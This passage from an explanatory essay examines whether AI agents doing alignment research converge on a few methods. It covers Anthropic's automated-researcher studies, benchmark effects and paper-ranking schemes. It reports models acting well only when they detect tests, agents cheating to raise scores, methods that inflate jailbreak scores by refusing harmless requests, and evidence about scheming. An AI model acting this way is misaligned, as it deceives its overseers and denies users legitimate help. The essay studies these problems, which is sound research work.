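Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment for a similar reason. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software, the top scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Lermen argues that a model cannot fake high capability, but it can fake good behaviour by behaving well only when it detects a test. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, although this awareness was stated in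 only about 1%. Research agents that optimised a safety score could therefore raise the score without making the model safer.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he expects automated experiments to help automate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. They could then try different methods for checking the model's work, and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce those results. The methods that succeeded might also help people judge conceptual alignment research. If this works, the shift towards measurable topics could be temporary.

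A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends on ideas that are hard to check. For example, some sources say the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters in about 1 millisecond, and others say 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The commenter believed that the shorter time was how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between nerve cells, and that researchers had mistaken this for reabsorption. If an AI points out a missing idea like this, people can usually check it, but they can't check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that experiments could probably test the explanation once someone had proposed it, which is true but doesn't ensure that anyone will propose it.

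### When many papers share one mistake

More research does not help much if it all depends on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But if the papers all rely on the same theory, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 10%.

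A search tool that showed agents a wider range of papers might make them less likely to share a theory. However, Bowkis and colleagues also trace shared errors to the agents' common weights, training data and methods, which a different ranking would not change. They also expect agents to eventually invent their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that tried to improve scores on it.

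One reader thought the paper focused too much on misplaced confidence and not enough on weak evidence. If people know that some AI-written research is bad but can't tell which parts, they will sensibly give all of it less weight. The reader guessed that millions of AI-written papers might change opinions only as much as thousands of human-written ones, leaving people closer to what they already believed. This could also entrench the dominant approaches, because evidence against them would carry less weight.

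### Whether people or models are the bottleneck

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen during a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI becomes capable enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejects the assumption behind this forecast. It argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. On this view, even more capable agents would need institutions to choose good problems and use the results.

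Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also thinks people will remain the bottleneck. AI is quickly taking over technical work, but researchers still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, and expected senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable. Their influence could broaden the field if they disagree about what matters, or narrow it if a few people choose the problems for thousands of agents.

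Wentworth had described a similar bottleneck in early 2023, in an essay on AI tools for alignment research. He wrote that coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. He compared most people who planned such tools to founders who design lab products for biologists without having worked in a lab. He thought they had almost no experience of the hard problems and often built tools to avoid those problems. He thought tools like Google Search could plausibly double researchers' productivity, or at best increase it by a factor of five to ten.

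A builder of such tools mostly agreed. The builder had already spent six months learning to do alignment research, thought that was too short, and planned to keep doing research while building tools for it. But the builder was aiming for at least a tenfold gain, the top of Wentworth's range. Under Wentworth's later essay, another commenter worried that automated alignment research would have its own streetlight effect, because both models and researchers are biased towards easier problems. The commenter wanted to build software that directed AI towards the core problems.

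### Testing what sets the agenda

If funding and ease of measurement determine what alignment researchers work on, changing how search tools rank papers might lead them to read more widely but would have little effect on which projects they choose. If what they read has more influence, their new projects should change too.

A funder could test this with two random assignments among the same group of newcomers. The first would give half of them a search tool that ignores popularity and the rest an ordinary one. The second would give half of them two years of funding with no results due and require the rest to reapply after six months. Reviewers who did not know the assignments would then classify each person's next project. If longer funding led people to neglected topics and the search tool did not, ranking would be a minor cause of narrowing. A similar experiment with research agents would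 be much faster, and could vary the ranking and the score they are told to improve.

Ranking could also affect only researchers who are free to act on what they read. In that case, the new search tool would change what newcomers work on if they had two years of funding, but not if they needed results within six months. An experiment that tested only the search tool, on researchers with short grants, would wrongly suggest that ranking makes no difference.

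## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic come closest to showing what happens when research agents, which the company calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), choose their own alignment methods. Both teams sorted their agents' ideas into method families, groups that share one basic technique, and found that agents left to themselves tended to settle on a few families. Neither team varied the ranking of papers, so the studies can't measure the effect of popularity. They provide more evidence about the other possible causes of narrowing.

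### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than the people who train them, those people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak language model judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and a stronger model had to learn the task from those judgements, mistakes included. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

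PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent ran its own experiments, posted its findings on a shared forum and could download the others' code. The agents' best method reached 0.97.

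This comparison favors the agents because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so the top score is partly luck. But luck can't explain most of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top-scoring method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers, a task the team had kept out of the agents' search.

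### Nine agents and eleven method families

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much each training example counts. The other team received no directions. Claude then sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, including data filtering, distillation and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

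The team measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all families

Here p is the share of ideas in a family. If seven of eight ideas belong to one family and the eighth to another, H is 7/8 × 0.193 + 1/8 × 3, or 0.54 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy.

| How eight ideas divide among families | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal families |
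|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 1 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 4, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |

Nine agents with one idea each can reach at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

The undirected agents soon converged on a few families of methods, including self-training, and their entropy collapsed. The directed agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic reports that even the undirected agents, despite their narrow search, scored almost three times the human researchers' 0.23.

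The experiment had only one team of each kind, so it does not establish that diversity caused the better result. The directions also came from people who knew the problem, so a hint to try interpretability tools might have helped even if all nine agents had received it. A third team with one shared hint would have tested that.

In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, again including self-training. More sampling, verification and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Claude wrote the ideas before any agent had tested them, so the skew could not have come from their scores or from other agents' results on them. It probably reflects what the model had learned in training. The team did not repeat these runs at full scale.

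In the same runs, agents did best when they could browse all of the other agents' findings in their own workspace, and worse when they had to query a database. Wen and colleagues compare this to researchers who read broadly and find connections that a targeted search would miss. Evans believed scientists lost a similar benefit when they stopped leafing through printed journals.

### A method that failed at production scale

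The agents' two best methods did not work equally well on other tasks. The top method scored only 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspects that its way of reading the base model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the study it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

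One failed attempt is little evidence about the other methods, but it does show a drawback of converging. Agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work on, and if they all rely on the same quirk, all of their methods may fail when it disappears. A more varied team would have other methods to try.

### A shared survey and ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader set of problems. The study also exists under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking. A separate team of agents worked on each one:

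1. Four librarian agents search the web and write a shared survey, with one entry for each earlier method and a recipe for reproducing it.
2. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far. Each searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
3. Each agent writes up its first choice as a short paper with at least five references. A monitoring agent checks the code against the rules.
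4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model. The result and the code go to the shared forum, and the agent starts again.

A team continues for up to 48 hours or until it stops improving. Its method is scored on three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method has closed. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33%, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1. If it fails to improve one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

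The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an extension, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Searching on the production model itself avoided the earlier study's transfer problem.

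### Convergence across 1,601 methods

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of those for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues call each case a "method monoculture". Each team's most common training method made up at least 88% of its proposals in seven of the ten teams, and between 51% and 61% in the other three.

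These figures make the search look narrower than it was, because they sort ideas into only five broad categories. Two methods in the largest category, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), can use very different examples. Chen and colleagues also sorted the ideas into finer families, seven to ten for each failure. By that count, entropy averaged about half its maximum. For a failure with eight families, that is 1.5 bits, the same as if the ideas were split evenly among about three families. Most teams still settled on one family partway through, but those working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

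An agent built the finer families from the existing literature, so they measure how widely a team explored known approaches but can't show whether the team found a new one.

### Five possible causes

Chen and colleagues say the dominant literature drove the convergence. The agents did see that literature, since every team started from a shared survey and every proposal had to cite earlier work. They do not say, however, that the librarians ranked papers by citations. The example entry in the paper has a relevance rating, a recipe and sources, but no citation count. The librarians' web searches may have favoured well-known papers, but nobody measured whether they did. The convergence is therefore evidence that agents follow published methods, but only weak evidence about ranking papers by popularity.

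The team tested parts of the system by removing them from the sycophancy search. The table shows the share of the gap closed after 150 scored methods.

| Internet | Survey | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Without internet access, the result was 20.7% without the survey and 29.4% with it. But each row is a single run, and when the team repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps in the table. The top two rows also suggest that removing internet access improved the agents' work, which would be odd. Because the table compares scores, even a reliable gain would show only that the survey helped the agents, not that it narrowed their choices.

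The model's own preferences are a strong alternative to the literature as an explanation for the narrow range of ideas. All five researchers in a team were the same model, and the skewed pool of ideas in the earlier study shows that Claude can favour a few directions without a survey. Agents outside Anthropic's system behave similarly. *ResearchGym* (2026) examined more than 20 runs on one machine-learning task and found that every method followed the same template. The agents rarely searched the literature, though their prompt strongly encouraged it, so shared reading can't have been the main reason. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) suggests that such clustering may be built into current models and that adding more agents may not fix it. Preferences that come from training data still reflect the literature indirectly, and neither Anthropic study can separate the effect of the model's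 preferences from that of the literature.

The leaderboard could also have led the agents to converge on similar methods. It ranked methods by score, and the forum supplied the code, so extending the leading method was often the easiest next step. The leaderboard resembled the popularity counts in the Music Lab, except that a high rank reflected a test result instead of other people's choices. A team usually wants to converge on a method that tests well. Comparing the entropy of the run without the forum to that of the full system could help show how much the agents copied each other.

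Time limits and other rules restricted which methods the agents could use. Only 2 of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is among the best-known alignment techniques, so the agents weren't simply picking the most famous option. The rules also banned training data from larger models or from the agents themselves. That left the small model's own answers as an obvious source, and 74% of all methods used them. This rule may explain the near-unanimous choice on sycophancy as much as the 2023 paper does.

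Finally, the favoured method may simply have scored best. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with restrictions. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, but free to build any training data the main rules allowed, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also use a form of self-distillation, training the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7%. The unrestricted search closed 26.4%. These are single runs, but the differences are large. Agents that divided their effort evenly among all known methods would probably have wasted much of it on this failure. The dominant method seems to owe most of its popularity here to its results, so there is little sign of entrenchment.

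### Comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as an argument for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

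The human ideas were somewhat more original than the agents' ideas. Three Claude models rated each idea from 1 to 100 for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it after reading the literature. The human ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33, and the agents' winning methods averaged 36. On this scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques and 41 to 60 means a non-obvious adaptation, so the human average only just reached the higher band. Other research agents also mostly use known techniques. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of their best solutions and judged three of them novel.

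Human researchers can also converge on the same ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning idea used the same main mechanism, which was to train the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure. Both write-ups cite two of the same earlier papers on the subject. This is only one example, and the researchers could use AI assistants to find papers, though they had to come up with the concept themselves. Counting the 30 human ideas by method family would show whether people who know this literature try a wider range of methods than the agents do.

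### Requiring surprising ideas

Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with a novelty filter to push the agents away from their usual choices. An AI judge with web access had to rate a method above 60 for surprise before the agent could train it. Agents whose methods were rejected could try again without limit. The table compares the best method from the ordinary search with the best from the filtered one.

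| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating | 39 → 64 | 42 → 66 |
| Gap closed on the benchmarks | 23% → 34% | 41% → 41% |
| Safety in an open-ended audit | Worse | Much better |

The audit used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke the failure. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmarks, but in the audit it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, it matched the ordinary method's benchmark score and was far safer in the audit.

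Either result could be luck, because there was only one filtered search per failure. The 11-point gain on sycophancy is only slightly larger than the nearly nine-point gain from adding the survey, which the team treated as only suggestive. The evidence is stronger that agents can leave the standard methods without losing benchmark performance. The agents had less conventional ideas available but did not choose them until someone made them do so.

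### Whether breadth improves results

Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of the agents' search did not correlate with performance. Entropy stayed roughly flat over a run, declining slightly, while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence against the value of diversity, because the best score so far can never fall and would rise during a run whether variety helped, hurt or made no difference. A better test would compare teams that explored widely with teams that did not.

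Other benchmarks suggest that breadth helps. *FML-bench* (2025) found that wider exploration was associated with better results on five machine-learning tasks, although the choice of language model also mattered. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites work by Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. These findings are also correlations, and a more capable agent might explore more and score higher.

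The timing of the gains is weak evidence that exploration helped. On average, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues describe as the exploratory phase, but almost any search makes its largest gains early. If a team drew 160 methods at random, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, its best score after 40 draws would average 98% of its final best. Average variety also changed little over the runs, so the early phase was not much more exploratory than the rest.

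The agents did abandon a dominant method when another worked better. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and on concealing uncertainty, teams began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through. Using scores, they corrected an early habit within 48 hours, whereas correction through a citation ranking can take years. Both methods were already well established, so the switch doesn't show that a team would have found an obscure one.

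### Why assigned directions stopped helping

In the earlier study, assigned directions were associated with more variety and a higher score. Chen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly and found no benefit. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs that didn't.

Another experiment on jailbreaks compared three types of team, with seven runs of each. One type received no human idea, one shared a single idea, and in the third each of the five agents received a different idea. All three performed about equally, with the unguided teams slightly ahead.

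Different ideas kept the agents' methods more diverse only briefly. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. By the second half, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, equivalent to 1.3 equally common families.

This experiment therefore shows that starting agents on different ideas does not guarantee that they will keep exploring different ones. It can't show whether lasting variety would have helped, because no team had it. The instructions may be one reason variety didn't last. Agents had to implement the human idea faithfully first, but could then drop it if something else clearly worked better, and the leaderboard showed them what was working. In the earlier study, the directions were vague enough that an agent could borrow another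 agent's discovery and still follow its own direction. The two studies also used different models and tasks, which could also explain the contrast.

This suggests that a one-off change to the reading list would probably do little to stop alignment research as a whole from narrowing. If agents see the same scores and can copy the same code, they may converge regardless of what they read first.

### What a fixed benchmark can reward

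All of these comparisons take the benchmarks as given, but Chen and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each trying to improve its score on a single benchmark. All three succeeded, but on benchmarks they had not seen, their winning methods did no better on average than an untrained model. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests. Using several benchmarks at once reduces this problem, which is why the main study did so.

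Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores may mean little. For deception and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. Lower numbers mean greater safety.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

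Methods at the top of the leaderboard did almost no better in the audit than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations but can't yet tell which is right. The agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. If the first explanation is right, agents that keep refining one successful method are spending much of their time on improvements that don't make the model safer.

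Some agents in both studies also tried to raise their scores by cheating, and the teams excluded the attempts they caught.

The agents could not question the benchmarks. Suppose one of them concluded that the deception tests miss the most dangerous kind of deception, in which a model lies only when it is sure nobody can check. That might be the most valuable idea of the run, but it would score zero unless it also improved results on the existing tests. An agent working for a score has no reason to pursue it, even if its survey included every obscure paper on the subject. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They leave the choice of benchmarks to people, who could narrow the research before any agent reads a paper.

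## Ranking methods that give little-known papers a chance

A better search ranking can send some readers to little-known papers, though it can't fix a badly chosen benchmark. Researchers have proposed several ranking methods that give little-known items a chance, but they have tested few of them on real users and even fewer on research papers. All of these methods make readers spend some time on papers that turn out to be poor.

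### Comparing papers of the same age

PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, can also rank papers. A hypothetical reader starts at a random paper. At each step, the reader is equally likely to follow one of the current paper's references or jump to a random paper. A paper's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. A citation therefore counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring paper with a short reference list.

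Papers cite earlier work, so the imaginary reader drifts towards old papers. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, calculated PageRank for 449,935 physics papers published from 1893 to 2009. The oldest 2.5% of papers had 4.6 times their proportional share of the top 1%, and none of the newest 2.5% ranked there.

They corrected this by comparing each paper with the 1,000 or so published closest to it in time:

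rescaled score = (paper's score − mean for papers of similar age) / standard deviation for papers of similar age

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The same formula works for citation counts. Suppose a paper from 2016 has 300 citations, and papers of its age average 100 with a standard deviation of 200. Its rescaled score is (300 − 100)/200 = 1. A paper from 2025 has 12 citations, but papers of its age average 3 with a standard deviation of 3. It scores (12 − 3)/3 = 3 and ranks above the older paper.

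The team tested the method on 87 papers that the editors of the American Physical Society's journals had chosen as milestones. Rescaled PageRank ranked these papers better than ordinary PageRank did until they were 15 to 18 years old, and better than plain or rescaled citation counts did at every age. CiteRank, a version of PageRank that starts more of its imaginary readers at recent papers, did slightly better than rescaled PageRank for about the first six years after publication and much worse after that.

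The table shows how four papers ranked at the end of 2009. The first three are on the editors' list.

| Paper | PageRank | Rescaled PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Bose-Einstein condensation in sodium gas (1995) | 63 | 2 |
| Quantum teleportation (1993) | 53 | 11 |
| Negative refraction and the perfect lens (2000) | 281 | 12 |
| Theory of superconductivity (1957) | 2 | 36 |

This is good evidence that adjusting for age finds important recent work sooner. But the editors chose the milestones with hindsight and presumably knew which papers had become famous, so the test partly measures how early a method detects fame. The adjustment also doesn't help a paper that ranks below others of its own age. Mariani and colleagues expect it to undervalue sleeping beauties and overvalue some young papers whose burst of citations won't last.

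Alignment may have too few papers for this version of the method. Silva and Oduro counted only 900 AI safety papers at conferences from 2020 to 2024, so a group of 1,000 would compare a paper from 2020 with everything up to 2025. A smaller group would remove more of the age bias, but a single very popular paper could then distort the average. Papers could also be ranked only against others on the same topic, such as agent foundations. That would directly help a small approach, although 37 papers in six years are hardly enough for a reliable average.

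### Random slots

*The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (Zhang, Medo and colleagues, 2018) simulates what happens when a whole community keeps using one ranking. Papers arrive one at a time until there are 10,000, and each cites six earlier ones. Some citations go to papers in proportion to their quality, which the simulation fixes in advance. The rest depend on the ranking, and the paper in position r receives them in proportion to 1/r^a. The larger a is, the less often readers look below the top of the ranking.

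When 70% of citations followed the ranking and a was 1, ranking by total citations produced a correlation of only 0.12 between a paper's quality and its final citations. Ranking by age-adjusted citations raised this to 0.35 and spread citations over more papers. The size of the gain depends on the assumptions, but the age-adjusted ranking did better throughout the range the team tried.

The team then gave five of the top ten places to papers drawn at random, which spread citations further. When most citations followed the ranking, the random places made little difference to quality if a was below 1 but lowered quality if a was above 1. The formula suggests this is because the top ten places attract a larger share of the citations that follow the ranking as a rises: about 3% when a is 0.5, 30% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2. Random papers in half of those places therefore receive few citations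 when a is 0.5 but can receive many when it is 2.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the simulation to two sets of real physics papers. For papers on networks, the simulation fit best with *a* = 0.5, where random slots do little harm. They had to use citations as a stand-in for quality, so the fit can't show whether better papers would have won. The data also reflect how physicists behaved before AI assistants. An assistant that returns only a list of ten papers could push its users towards the range of *a* where random slots do harm.

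The best test on people comes from *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005), in which 962 volunteers visited a site with 1,000 jokes and quotations. Each item expired after at most 30 days and was replaced by a new one. The site randomly assigned visitors to two groups. One group saw the items in order of their "funny" votes. The other saw the same kind of list, except that items nobody had viewed appeared in random order from position 21. Over the last 15 days of the 45-day test, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

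Pandey and colleagues recommend, based on simulations, giving about one in ten places in the ranking to pages that nobody has visited, starting from the first or second position. More randomness would displace too many pages already known to be good.

This method works unusually well for jokes because a visitor can judge one in seconds and the vote immediately helps the next visitor. Good jokes are also much more common than neglected classics. Only about one in 19,000 uncited physics papers was found to have been recognised later, so someone who read one uncited paper a day would take 52 years on average to find one of these. The true share of valuable papers may be higher, but a research tool should still fill its random slots only with papers that fit the query.

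### A bonus for papers few people have read

Random slots treat all unread papers alike, and they give no further help to a paper that has had a handful of readers. An exploration bonus raises a paper's score according to how little anyone knows about it:

score = average usefulness + 0.3 × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times people have read this paper, N is the total number of readings of all papers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses N = 1,000 and two invented papers.

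| Paper | Readings | Average usefulness | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 200 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Little known | 4 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The tool recommends the little-known paper, even though its readers have so far found it less useful, because four readings are too few for a reliable average. The paper falls behind again after 22 more readings if its average stays at 0.5, but stays in front if its average rises to 0.7. The bonus balances exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the option that looks best now), and the factor of 0.3 sets how much the tool explores.

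Exploring may have led 22 people to read a slightly worse paper here. This downside is larger for papers with no readers, because their bonus is infinite. A tool that followed the formula strictly would recommend each of the 2,182 papers in Silva and Oduro's count once before recommending any of them twice.

The main obstacle to using the formula in alignment is that it also needs a measure of usefulness. Readers can say whether a paper was interesting, but citations already measure something close to that. It may take years to learn whether a paper's method will keep a much more capable system safe. Usefulness also depends on the reader's project, so a paper on corrigibility could be vital to one person and useless to the next 20.

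Ratings would be scarce as well. Färber and colleagues note that scholarly recommenders cover far more papers than they have users, so many papers get no feedback. AI readers could supply the missing ratings at low cost, but copies of one model tend to agree. Two hundred ratings from the same model may contain little more information than a few, and the formula would then understate the uncertainty in a paper's score.

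### Lists that must be varied

A tool can also require variety within each list. One common way is to choose papers one at a time and subtract points for resembling a paper already on the list:

score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the closest paper on the list

Suppose the first paper on the list is about training on human feedback. A second paper on the same method, with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to the first of 0.9, scores 0.36. An interpretability paper with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.43, so it is ranked second. A simpler version caps the number of papers from any one method family.

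These methods make the list somewhat less relevant, and someone who wants every recent paper on one technique would find it annoying. Similarity scores can also make an old idea look new when a paper describes it in new vocabulary, and the effect of a cap depends on who sorted the papers into families.

A varied list for each reader doesn't guarantee variety across a community. If everyone who asks about deception gets the same ten papers from ten method families, no one is shown papers from an eleventh. Random slots avoid this because they give different people different papers. For teams of AI agents, Chupilkin suggests giving each agent a different part of the search, and also proposes comparing popularity counts with recommendations that highlight underexplored papers. Neither idea has been tested yet. Anthropic's related experiments with a novelty filter and assigned directions concerned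 which ideas agents tried, not which papers they read.

### Letting readers set the weights

Dunivin and Smaldino would let the person searching decide how much relevance, popularity and recency count. Their redesigned search engine has a separate control for each, which users can change for each search. In the worked example at the start, raising the weight on relevance from 50% to 80% would put the obscure paper first.

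For people who don't want to adjust anything, the engine could try different settings and ask which results were better. It could also offer a mode that favours moderately popular papers, or add random noise to every paper's popularity score. A little noise would mostly reorder papers that were nearly tied. In the worked example, even noise that moved each citation percentile by up to 50 percentile points would put the obscure paper first less than 1% of the time.

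They also describe an AI assistant that reports what a search has found and suggests changes. In their example, a researcher studying open-source software communities asks for work that draws on ecology or animal behaviour and is not by the three most-cited authors. The assistant finds some studies of craft guilds and asks whether to look for more. The researcher still judges which papers are relevant.

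The essay does not test any of this. Dunivin and Smaldino expect most users to ignore the controls, but think researchers would benefit more than most because their needs are specialised. That seems right for someone who already suspects a search is missing something. A newcomer to alignment who has never heard of agent foundations has no reason to turn popularity down, so the default setting would matter more than the controls. The controls should also change the ranking formula, since telling a model to ignore prestige has only partly worked.

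### New ways to cheat

Each method changes what a dishonest author would try to fake. Age adjustment makes early citations very valuable. In the example above, buying nine citations would raise an average 2025 paper's score from 0 to 3, but would raise a 2016 paper's score by less than 0.05.

An exploration bonus rewards papers for being new to the system, so an author could keep uploading slightly different versions of the same work. Random slots give each document a chance of being shown, so someone could gain exposure by using a language model to generate many documents with little effort. A variety rule can favour a paper that describes an ordinary method in unusual terms. Checking that each document is real and distinct before it enters the pool would help with all of these problems, but someone has to do that work, and strict rules could shut out forum posts again.

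### When variety helps a community

A community could gain from sending people to papers that look worse. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a well-known explanation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact better. Each uses whichever treatment seems more promising, and they can learn more about the new one only if someone tries it.

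The four researchers initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The last two try it, and by bad luck each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If all four hear about both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody will ever discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have fallen to 56%, and they would have kept trying the new treatment.

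Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard everything, but they took much longer. This was because a run of good or bad results directly influenced only the scientist who got it and that scientist's neighbours.

The advantage is real but fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings. Zollman's options had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials per round, raising the better option to 51% cut the advantage of sharing less to under two percentage points, and at 52.5% it vanished. Larger groups gained little even in the original, difficult case:

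| 100 scientists | Settle on the better option | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares with everyone | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each shares with two neighbours | 100% | 1,977 |

Sharing less helped only when groups were small, data were scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities meet these conditions. Alignment research meets some of them, since its evidence is often ambiguous and many of its approaches have few researchers. But the model assumes that experiments eventually reveal the better option, which may not be true of methods meant for systems that don't exist yet.

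They also point out that withholding data is a strange way to address a lack of data. A community can share everything and still avoid settling too early if some of its members are stubborn or sometimes try the option that looks worse. In a related model, groups that explored more in this way did better when everyone shared. This is a reason to prefer random slots and exploration bonuses to hiding results, since the slots and bonuses give people more to read and take little away.

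Research agents could all start out preferring the old option, and then none of them would test the new one, however much or little they shared with each other. These simulations mostly avoid that problem because the simulated scientists start with different random beliefs. In a group of ten, the chance that all of them initially prefer the old option is only about one in 1,000. If ten copies of one model all held the same random belief, the chance would be one in two.

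In the simulations in Jingyi Wu's *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. A shared leaderboard might apply this to agents by showing each agent one random method that beats its own, instead of the whole ranking. The agents would probably improve more slowly at first.

### Paying for neglected approaches

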